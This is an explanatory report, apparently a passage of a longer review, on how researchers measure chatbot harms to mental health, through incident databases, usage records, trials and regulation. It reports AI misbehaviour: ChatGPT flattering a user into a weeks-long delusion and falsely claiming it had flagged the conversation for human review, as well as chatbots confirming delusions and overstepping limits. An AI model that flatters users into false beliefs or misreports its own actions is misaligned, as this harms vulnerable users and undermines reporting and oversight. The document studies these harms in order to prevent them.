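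The design works well for vaccines because a vaccination has a date and any reaction usually follows within weeks. Chatbot use is harder to study, mainly because of reverse causation. If people turn to a chatbot when they are already getting worse, their emergencies will fall in periods of heavy use even if the chatbot is harmless. Researchers can check whether emergencies were already more common in the weeks just before heavy use began. If so, the decline probably came first.

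A better approach is to define exposure by a model update, as in the natural experiments that Parikh and colleagues suggest. Suppose a faulty update, like the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, reaches 500 million people for five days. An emergency that normally affects 1 in 50,000 people every six months would happen to about 275 of them in that time. If the update raised the rate by 20%, there would be 55 more. Researchers could detect that increase by comparing those days with the weeks before and after, and with users of a rival chatbot. The main obstacle is getting enough health records. With records for only 1% of users, researchers would expect fewer than three emergencies in the five days and could not detect a 20% increase.

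The self-controlled design also assumes that the effect wears off when exposure ends. If someone loses their friends because of months of heavy use, they will still be lonely in the months after they stop. Those months count as unexposed in the analysis, so the comparison would understate the harm. The method is therefore reasonable for crises that soon follow a change, but a poor choice for lost skills or slow isolation.

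### AI incident databases

Two public databases, built mostly from news stories, are the closest thing AI has to a drug regulator's collection of reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes both. Volunteers submit articles to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what to include. The database had 1,460 incidents when the paper was written. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which sorts news automatically, had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, or events that could plausibly have led to harm.

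The larger number partly reflects double counting. The OECD's software groups articles about the same event only if they appear within four days of each other, so a follow-up story months later can count as a new incident. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's database for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found 77 matches for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, three individual cases remained.

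Before a harm can enter such a database, someone has to notice it, recognise that AI was involved, record it and tell a reporter. The database then has to pick up the story, and the story has to fit its definition of an incident. The chances of passing these six steps multiply. As an illustration with invented percentages, if a sudden, dramatic harm has an 80% chance of passing each step, 26% of such harms will get in, but if a slow, diffuse one has a 20% chance, about 1 in 16,000 will. Mengesha and colleagues likewise conclude that the biases multiply. A chatbot that produces a shocking reply in English has a good chance of inclusion, while a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes may never appear, because no single applicant can see the pattern.

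*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (2026) examines 71 news articles about 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with complete data, 35 reported a suicide and only 12 a psychiatric hospitalisation, although hospitalisation is far more common in the population. Just one of the 61 relied on police or medical records. The search used words such as "suicide" and "psychosis", so it would have missed milder harms, but the search terms don't explain why the articles reported more suicides than hospitalisations.

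A proportional reporting ratio (PRR) calculated from these databases would mean little. Under-reporting distorts the ratio unless it affects all kinds of events about equally, and journalists are more likely to report striking events.

Rising counts are just as hard to interpret. The number of recorded incidents is roughly

$$\text{people exposed} \times \text{harm per person} \times \text{share reported}.$$

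The number of reported cases can triple even as chatbots become safer for each user. This would happen if three times as many people used them, each user's risk halved, and journalists became twice as likely to report a case.

Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and exposure separately, and try this on conversations about suicide and self-harm. They estimate that Americans had about 4 million such conversations with chatbots in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones. The number of these cases rose by two-thirds, while their share of all such conversations fell from 60% to 33%. After allowing for uncertainty in the estimates, they calculate a 59% probability that use rose while harm per conversation fell.

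Separating the two trends is better than counting news stories, but the totals are probably much too high because Mengesha and colleagues took the share of bad replies from OpenAI's tests, which use deliberately difficult conversations. The trend may be more reliable than the totals, since a constant error would cancel out, but such tests can also exaggerate how much a new model has improved.

Better official reporting would help, but few laws require it. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models, but authorities don't have to combine or publish the reports. California's law, and New York's from 2027, cover only a handful of leading developers, who must report only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. According to Mengesha and colleagues, no other jurisdiction required reports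 specific to AI as of May 2026.

### A delusion a million words long

In 2025, Allan Brooks complained to OpenAI after nearly a month of conversations with ChatGPT had persuaded him that the fate of the world depended on him. Steven Adler, who had previously led safety projects at OpenAI, analysed the full transcript with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025).

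The transcript is more than a million words long. ChatGPT told Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet, encouraged him to build science-fiction devices such as a personal energy shield, and urged him to warn the US National Security Agency. When Brooks realised that none of it was true, he asked ChatGPT to report what had happened. It said it had flagged the conversation for human review, and repeated this when he asked again hours later. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot flag conversations for human review.

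Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. He wrote back that he was reporting serious psychological harm, and received a general message about chatbots making mistakes. A system of spontaneous reports would work poorly if reports were handled this way. ChatGPT's false claim that it had alerted the company could also reduce reporting, since users who believe it have less reason to contact the company themselves.

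Adler ran part of the transcript through classifiers, automated graders that OpenAI and MIT had developed and published earlier that year. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* reports that in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks. Futurism reports that more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness.

These percentages don't show on their own that unwavering agreement distinguishes conversations like Brooks's from harmless ones. A chatbot that helps someone plan a holiday may also agree with nearly everything they write, without causing harm. Researchers would have to run the same classifiers on long conversations that ended well and compare the results.

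The case is stronger evidence about mechanism. It shows that ChatGPT could sustain a delusion for weeks, and it records the order in which Brooks and ChatGPT added to the delusion. Stanford researchers found a similar pattern in other transcripts, in which a user presents a grandiose or paranoid idea and the model, according to Stanford HAI, affirms it without the pushback a friend would offer. Case reports can also reveal problems that nobody was looking for, as those of eight patients in Boston did for diethylstilbestrol. The Brooks case revealed that a chatbot can invent a reporting procedure, which few people would have thought to test for.

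A single transcript can't show whether Brooks would have developed some other delusion without ChatGPT, or how often cases like his occur. Fortune (2025) cites at least 17 reported cases of delusional spirals, but that figure has the same problems as any other count of reports.

### How common the warning signs are

OpenAI can search its own records instead of waiting for complaints. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) estimates how many users show signs of serious problems in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time.

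| Sign in the user's messages | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong to more than one group, so the numbers can't simply be added. The numbers are also sensitive to small errors in detection. Suppose 0.02% of users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1 in 2,000 other users. It will flag about 0.07% of users, and nearly three-quarters of those will be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to find the real cases.

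Even accurate figures would measure only prevalence, how many people have a problem at a given time. Some of ChatGPT's users would be suicidal or psychotic in any given week even if it didn't exist. To estimate its effect, researchers would need the weekly rate of the same problems among people of the same age, country and psychiatric history who don't use it.

Existing surveys can't show whether the 0.15% of users OpenAI counts each week is above or below the background rate of suicide planning. In recent US government surveys, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. If each was at risk for only one week, the weekly rate would be about 0.03%, and if the risk lasted half the year, it would be 0.7%. OpenAI's figure lies between the two. Survey respondents are also asked directly, whereas OpenAI counts only those who bring the subject up with a chatbot. A fair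 comparison would give users and non-users the same questionnaire, or use medical records for both.

Researchers would also need to separate new cases from old ones. A chatbot might start few episodes of psychosis but make existing ones last longer by agreeing with the person's delusions. If episodes lasted twice as long, twice as many people would be ill in any given week, even with no increase in new cases. Attachment to ChatGPT, by contrast, can't occur without using it, but the person might otherwise have become equally attached to a rival chatbot or an online game.

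OpenAI could learn more by using the same classifier to track these figures across model updates. But it warns that it will keep refining its methods and that future figures may not be comparable. Outsiders have to rely on what the company chooses to publish. In a passage quoted by Santa Clara University, Adler points out that AI companies are more likely to release analyses that reflect well on them.

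### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Usage records can also reveal subtler problems than a crisis. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs that it might be disempowering its users. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are false, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Sharma and McCain, two of the four authors, worked at Anthropic at the time.

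A transcript seldom reveals a person's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The most common severe rating was for potential to distort someone's view of reality, which applied to about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). A conversation received this rating if, for instance, Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot.

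Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of use. An overall average would therefore hide most of the problem. In many of the conversations about relationships, users asked what to say to a partner, and Claude wrote complete messages for them to send.

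Sharma and colleagues also looked for evidence that the potential harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In another 0.018%, they had done something that didn't fit their values, such as sending a message drafted by Claude that they later regretted, and typical comments included "it wasn't me".

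Sharma and colleagues consider these figures probably a lower bound, because most people who regret following a chatbot's advice won't return to the same conversation to say so. That is a fair point, but false alarms by the model would inflate the figures. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of any human rating except "severe".

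The study also analyzes each conversation separately, so it can't show how the problem is distributed among people. If severe distortion occurred at random, someone who had 100 conversations a year would have about a 7% chance of at least one case, but most cases may instead come from a few people who return to the same delusion every day. The definition of disempowerment excludes most loss of skills. A programmer who can no longer work without Claude counts as disempowered only if the loss affects their ability to see the world accurately or act on their values.

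Conversations with moderate or severe potential got more thumbs-up ratings than average. This agrees with Cheng and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy and extends the pattern to people using a chatbot for their own purposes. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues rightly don't attribute the rise to any particular model, because the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

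### What researchers have published on mental health

Academic research on these harms is growing quickly, but little of it measures harm directly. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, August 2026) found 119 relevant articles.

| Subject | Articles | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| General discussions of harm | 32 | Argument only |
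| Use for mental health support | 29 | 18 tests of replies to invented cases |
| Relying on chatbots for thinking | 15 | A mixture, including 3 experiments |
| Emotional dependence | 36 | 19 surveys made at a single time |
| "AI psychosis" | 7 | 6 conceptual articles and 1 test of replies |

The strongest evidence comes from experiments in which people who let a chatbot think for them then did worse on related tasks. Results for critical thinking are mixed, and nobody has studied the long-term effects. Diel and colleagues found no study of psychosis that measured the effect on patients, although this harm receives some of the most alarming news coverage.

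Most studies of dependence can't show which came first, the chatbot use or the distress. One exception is a study that assessed 3,843 adolescents twice. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. This supports the view that troubled people turn to chatbots, though two measurements could easily miss a small effect of dependence on distress.

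Diel and colleagues deliberately left out research on benefits, so their review can't show whether the harms outweigh the benefits. They included preprints and did not assess the quality of the studies. The reviewers agreed only moderately about which articles to include (a kappa of 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also describes the MIT trial of 981 ChatGPT users as randomized, but later states that the search found no randomized trials.

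### From reports to the next model's tests

Reports and usage records can improve the tests that developers run before the next release. OpenAI describes a cycle in which it defines a type of harm, measures it in tests and real conversations, checks its definitions with outside experts, changes the model and measures again. This cycle produced OpenAI's October 2025 tests of emotional reliance and mental health emergencies, as well as a set of difficult long conversations based on real-world scenarios. A developer could similarly use Brooks's case to test whether a distressed user can get a new model to claim that it has alerted the company.

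Usage records can also help testers choose what to cover. Sharma and colleagues found that problems were at least eight times as common in conversations about relationships as in those about software, so a test made up mostly of programming questions would miss nearly all of them.

Post-release records can then show whether better test scores carried over to ordinary use. OpenAI's October 2025 figures allow a rough check on three subjects. For each, the table shows how much the share of replies that broke the company's guidelines fell compared with the August version of GPT-5.

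| Subject | Fall on OpenAI's difficult test | Estimated fall in real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 89% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% | About 80% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% |

The tests overstated the progress on two subjects but not on suicide and self-harm. A developer that records this comparison for each release can learn how far to trust its tests. Both columns still depend on judgements about what makes a good reply, and the clinicians who graded replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

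This process works only for harms that leave a trace in a complaint or a transcript. To find the others, the developer would have to survey the same random sample of users about their lives repeatedly over months.

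## Combining the evidence before a release decision

When a developer uses results from simulated users, experiments and trials to decide whether to release a product, the most common mistake is to read "no significant harm found" as "safe". Suppose that in a trial with 175 people per group, users of a new chatbot end up 0.05 standard deviations (SD) lonelier than the comparison group. The 90% confidence interval runs from −0.13 to 0.23 SD, so the chatbot could be mildly helpful or quite harmful. The developer could truthfully report that it had found no significant harm, but a trial this small can miss a real harm, and a smaller one would be even more likely to miss it.

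Researchers make the same mistake about social media. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* that researchers reviewing the evidence tend to favour randomized trials, which often find small or null effects, and then conclude that concerns about harm are overstated.

### Ruling out a harm

A non-inferiority trial reverses the burden of proof. Someone first fixes a margin $M$, the largest harm they will tolerate. The researchers then assume that the true harm $h$ is at least that large, and the product passes only if the data contradict this assumption:

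$$H_0: h \geq M \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: h < M.$$

The upper end of the confidence interval for the harm has to be below $M$. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) explains this method for showing that a new drug works nearly as well as an old one. It doesn't cover safety studies, but the logic is the same.

If the product is in fact harmless, the number of people per group needed to rule out a harm of 0.05 SD, with 80% power and a one-sided 5% test, is

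$$n = \frac{2(1.645 + 0.84)^2}{0.05^2} \approx 4{,}900.$$

The FDA normally uses a stricter 2.5% test, which raises the required number of people per group to about 6,300. A slightly harmful product needs a much larger trial, because its true effect is closer to the margin. If the true harm is 0.02 SD, the trial needs about 13,700 people per group. If the product makes people 0.05 SD less lonely, about 1,200 per group are enough.

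The table shows how statistical significance and the margin can lead to different conclusions. It uses 90% intervals, which correspond to a one-sided 5% test.

| People per group | Estimated harm (SD) | Significant harm? | Harm of 0.05 SD ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 | 0.05 (−0.13 to 0.23) | No | No |
| 4,900 | 0.00 (−0.03 to 0.03) | No | Yes |
| 20,000 | 0.02 (0.004 to 0.036) | Yes | Yes |
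| 4,900 | 0.10 (0.07 to 0.13) | Yes | No |

In the third row the product almost certainly does some harm, but less than the decision maker agreed to tolerate.

A badly run non-inferiority trial can make a harmful product look safe. Suppose a feature makes its users 0.06 SD lonelier. In a trial with 4,900 people per group, the feature has about a 2% chance of passing. If half the people assigned to the feature never open it, the average harm falls to 0.03 SD and the chance of passing rises to 26%. A developer could check the trial's ability to detect a real difference, which the FDA calls assay sensitivity, by adding a third group that does something likely to reduce loneliness, such as phoning a friend every day. If the trial can't detect a benefit in that group, its failure to find harm from the feature is weak evidence that the feature is safe.

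The FDA has applied margins to safety too. Its *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) asked companies developing drugs for type 2 diabetes to show, before applying for approval, that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events was below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. If a drug doesn't affect the risk, a trial with equal groups needs about 90 events for an 80% chance of ruling out a relative risk of 1.8, and about 460 to rule out 1.3. The two limits let a drug reach patients before the company had finished the larger trial.

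The FDA also warned against relying on the limit alone. A statistically significant estimated relative risk of 1.5 would not be reassuring, even if the upper end of its confidence interval was below 1.8.

### Who should set the margin

Statistics can't determine how much harm is tolerable. In the earlier example, a shift of 0.05 SD made about 1.4 million more of the 500 million users severely lonely. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the product does for everyone else and whether the harm is reversible.

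Pink Sheet's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that Pfizer, AstraZeneca and the industry's trade association found the FDA's definition of a clinically acceptable difference vague or subjective. The FDA kept its wording. The companies' complaint was reasonable, because they have to plan expensive trials around this difference, but a more precise definition would still have contained a value judgement.

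An AI developer knows its product best, but it also benefits from a generous margin. Amy Orben and Nathan Matias suggest in *Science* that panels of affected people, members of the public or experts could decide how much evidence of harm should be enough to start testing remedies. According to the University of Cambridge, the panels would require less evidence when a company obstructs independent research. Similar panels could set margins for releases. Whoever sets the margin should publish it before the trial starts, because a developer that has seen the results can choose a margin that its product meets.

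If developers compare each version only with the one before it, small harms can add up to more than the margin. An update that makes people 0.01 SD lonelier than the previous version would pass the trial with 4,900 people per group about 63% of the time. Ten such updates would add up to 0.1 SD, twice the margin. Developers can prevent this by comparing every version with the same fixed reference, such as the product before the first update.

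### A plan for a companion feature

Suppose a developer wants to add a companion mode, with a warm personality and a long memory, to a chatbot that 10 million adults use. An outside panel sets a margin of 0.05 SD for loneliness. The developer compares the chatbot with and without the new mode, in four stages.

| Stage | Size and length | What stops the release | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
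| Simulated users | 3,000 conversations over several sessions each; one week | Any reply that encourages self-harm, or more bad replies than the current version gives | Dependence on a chatbot whose replies all look acceptable |
| Brief experiment | 700 people per group; one conversation | People become less willing to take problems to friends | Effects that need weeks of use |
| Trial with a margin | 2,900 people per group; six weeks | The trial fails to rule out a harm of 0.05 SD | Severe harm to a small minority; rare crises |
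| Staged release | 1% of users, then 10%, then all but 5%; one year | Emergencies or loneliness cross a limit fixed in advance | Harm that takes years, or that reaches friends who don't use the chatbot |

The simulated users should argue back. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations with teenagers. When the teenager pushed back on an answer, the rate at which chatbots overstepped limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points. Li and colleagues also recommend varying the pauses between sessions, the memory settings and the order in which users disclose information. If none of the 3,000 conversations contains encouragement of self-harm, the true rate in conversations of this kind could still be as high as 0.1%, by the rule of three.

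For less serious faults, a rule against any bad reply would stop almost every release. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) counted red flags in simulated conversations. Even the safest system tested, Claude Sonnet 5, had at least one in 46.7% of its trials and at least five in 10%. Replika had at least five in 76.7%. The plan therefore compares the new mode with the current version for these faults. But simulated users can't become lonely or dependent, so a good result at this stage only justifies testing the mode with people.

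The brief experiment could detect a change of about 0.15 SD in people's willingness to take a problem to a friend. If willingness falls, the developer can alter the mode's personality and repeat the experiment within weeks. If it doesn't fall, the developer should proceed, but the result offers little reassurance because nobody has shown that this willingness predicts later loneliness.

The six-week trial needs fewer than 4,900 people per group because the developer measures loneliness beforehand. If the earlier scores account for half the variation, it needs about 2,500 per group, or 2,900 to allow for 15% dropping out. At $150 each, payments to participants would total about $870,000. The developer should recruit plenty of lonely people because they are likely to use the product. The FDA asked for older and sicker patients in the diabetes trials for the same reason. It also wanted an independent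 committee to classify heart attacks and strokes without knowing who had taken the drug. A similar committee could review psychiatric emergencies.

If the trial doesn't rule out a harm as large as the margin, the developer should run a larger trial if the estimated harm is 0.03 SD, but change the product if it is 0.10 SD. A mode can also pass the trial despite badly harming a small share of users. For example, a mode that made 1% of users lonelier by 2 SD and didn't affect the rest would have an average harm of 0.02 SD and a 44% chance of passing. Among 10 million users, it would badly affect 100,000. The developer should therefore also compare how many people in each group become much lonelier.

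During the staged release, the developer can use the holdback group and the stopping rule to detect some of what the trial missed. It can also check real conversations. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), an audit of the mental health chatbot Ash, recommends such checks as a complement to testing before release. The developer also needs a plan for withdrawing the mode, since people may be distressed at losing a companion, as some users of GPT-4o were. It could close the mode to new users at once and, unless the danger is acute, give existing users notice.

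The four stages miss some of the same harms. None will catch a harm that takes three years to appear, or one that the chatbot already causes without the companion mode. So if each stage catches half of all harmful features, together they will catch fewer than the 94% expected if their misses were independent.

### When the model changes before the study ends

The pre-release tests in this plan would take about three months, including recruitment and analysis. OpenAI published safety reports for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and for GPT-6 Astra in September, so a developer may replace a model before even a short trial of it ends. A year-long study will almost certainly describe a model that has already been replaced. Matias, quoted by the University of Cambridge, warns that research on technology can be out of date before researchers finish it.

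One solution is to run trials on behaviours that persist from one model to the next, as the Oxford trial did with warmth, and then measure only those behaviours in each new model. This fails when behaviours interact. Memory might be harmless in a cold chatbot and harmful in a warm one, and ten features that can each be on or off produce 1,024 combinations. This approach also can't cover a behaviour that first appears in the new model.

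Developers can also reuse an old model's results for a new one that behaves similarly. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's code of practice for advanced AI models lets a developer skip some of the work if a model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which requires three conditions. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the model to cause the harm, the model must score no higher on relevant capability tests, apart from a negligible error, and no other known difference may materially increase the risk. If the reference model later turns out not to qualify, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

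This rule suits dangers that grow with capability, such as help with building weapons, but it suits loneliness less well because a less capable model can be more flattering. It would be better to compare models on behaviours that trials have linked to harm. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* offers a partial template. It gave three generations of OpenAI models the same 14 mental health and companionship scenarios and scored each reply on six aspects of psychological safety. If an old model gives bad replies 10% of the time, a developer would need to grade about 11,000 replies from each model to show that the new one's rate is at most 1 percentage point higher. That much grading is affordable, but two models can match on everything measured and still affect people differently.

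Researchers can avoid relying on such comparisons by following the same people across many versions, as Doll and Hill followed British doctors for decades. They would record which version each person used and when, and could delay each update for a few randomly chosen people to measure its short-term effects. Mitchell and colleagues recommend asking participants for consent repeatedly in long studies, which makes sense if the product keeps changing. With a suitable comparison group, such a study could show whether years of chatbot use make people lonelier. But researchers would struggle to identify which version was responsible, and they would get their answer only after millions of people had been exposed.

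These methods work best together. A developer can use behavioural tests to approve routine updates, repeat the trial when a model differs noticeably from those already studied, and use the cohort to check whether the predictions were right.

### The dispute over cost and delay

Supporters of more testing point to industries that learned from disasters. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, describe how drug companies test in stages to protect patients and engineers simulate an aircraft before anyone flies it. They cite a US government estimate that car safety measures saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. They also argue that faults are cheaper to fix when developers find them early. Such testing needs money and institutions. Even running one set of standard benchmarks on 30 models in 2022 required $38,000 in fees for commercial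 models and 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the others.

The comparison with cars and aircraft is imperfect because crashes are easy to count and investigators can usually establish their causes. Engineers therefore soon learn whether a safety measure works, whereas a developer that tries to prevent loneliness may wait years for such feedback. This delay makes testing harder, but it also makes it riskier to rely on fixing problems after release.

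Orben and Matias argue that companies leave much of the safety research to independent scientists, who lack data and money, and then cite the lack of evidence when governments propose rules. Competition makes this worse. Vadlamani and colleagues describe a race in which companies put quick releases ahead of careful evaluation. A developer that spends three months on a trial may lose users to a rival that doesn't, which is a good argument for requiring the same tests of all developers.

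The best argument against long tests is that delay harms people too. If a companion mode would prevent one suicide attempt a year for every 10,000 users, withholding it from 10 million people for three months would result in 250 preventable attempts, which nobody would report as harms of testing. *Translating Scientific Evidence into Effective Policies for Health and Technology*, UDLAP's summary of a chapter by Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, warns that overly strict policies can reduce the benefits of digital platforms, though it adds that inaction can let harms persist.

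Tests also raise false alarms. With 80% power, one in five harmless features would fail the trial in the plan at the first attempt. If each of the other three stages had a 5% false-alarm rate, about 31% of harmless features would be held up at least once. Developers might respond by making chatbots colder and less useful, because cold chatbots pass the tests more easily.

Critics can also cite the FDA's diabetes rule, which the agency withdrew in *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) because none of the completed trials had found an increased risk of heart attacks and similar events caused by blocked blood flow. But some of the trials found that the drugs reduced the risk, a benefit that doctors might not otherwise have known about. In its draft replacement, the FDA still asks companies for long studies, with at least 1,500 patients treated for a year and 500 for two years, compared with 100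 patients for a year in the general guideline.

A rough calculation helps to show where the two sides disagree. Let $p$ be the probability that a feature is harmful and $s$ the probability that a test would catch the harm. The test delays release by $D$ months, and without it a harmful feature would stay in use for $L$ months. If a good feature does $G$ units of good a month and a harmful one does $H$ units of harm, testing is worthwhile when

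$$p \, s \, H L > (1-p) \, G D.$$

Suppose a feature has a 5% chance of being harmful, and a test that catches half of harmful features would delay release by three months. If the harm would otherwise go unnoticed for two years, the test is worthwhile when a harmful feature does at least 4.75 times as much harm a month as a good one does good. If users would notice the harm within a month, that ratio would have to be at least 114. Long tests therefore make most sense for harms that people are slow to notice, as long as the tests can detect them. If the test had only a 10% chance of catching the harm in the two-year case, the required ratio would rise from 4.75 to about 24.

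Li and colleagues take a middle position, where the evidence required depends on the product's role. They want developers to state which people, settings and lengths of use their evidence covers, and would let developers try reversible safeguards while stronger evidence develops. That seems right for a companion mode, which is meant to keep people coming back for months. Running the whole plan would be excessive for an update meant only to improve a chatbot's arithmetic, unless tests showed that the update had also changed the chatbot's personality.

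### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and xAI has signed the safety chapter.

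Signatories must consider risks to public mental health when they list the risks a model might pose. But the code names only four risks that they must always assess in full: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Other risks count as systemic only if they are specific to the most advanced capabilities, among other conditions. A developer could argue that loneliness doesn't qualify, because older and weaker chatbots can cause it too. Harmful manipulation means the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, which doesn't obviously include dependence that nobody intended.

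The code lets developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, as long as they justify those criteria and add a safety margin for uncertainty. They may release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and must monitor it afterwards. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which is shorter than the six-week trial in the plan.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires operators of online platforms and search engines designated as very large to assess systemic risks every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The Commission designates services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The risks include serious negative consequences for people's physical and mental well-being, which fits slow harms better than the AI Act's definition does. However, these duties apply to a popular chatbot only if the Commission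 designates it or it is part of a designated service.

American state laws on companion chatbots concentrate on crises and disclosure. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, also requires a procedure for suicidal thoughts. It requires operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

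None of these laws requires a randomized trial or limits how much lonelier a product may make its users. California's referral counts can't substitute for either, because a rise could mean that more users are in crisis or that the chatbot has become better at recognising them.
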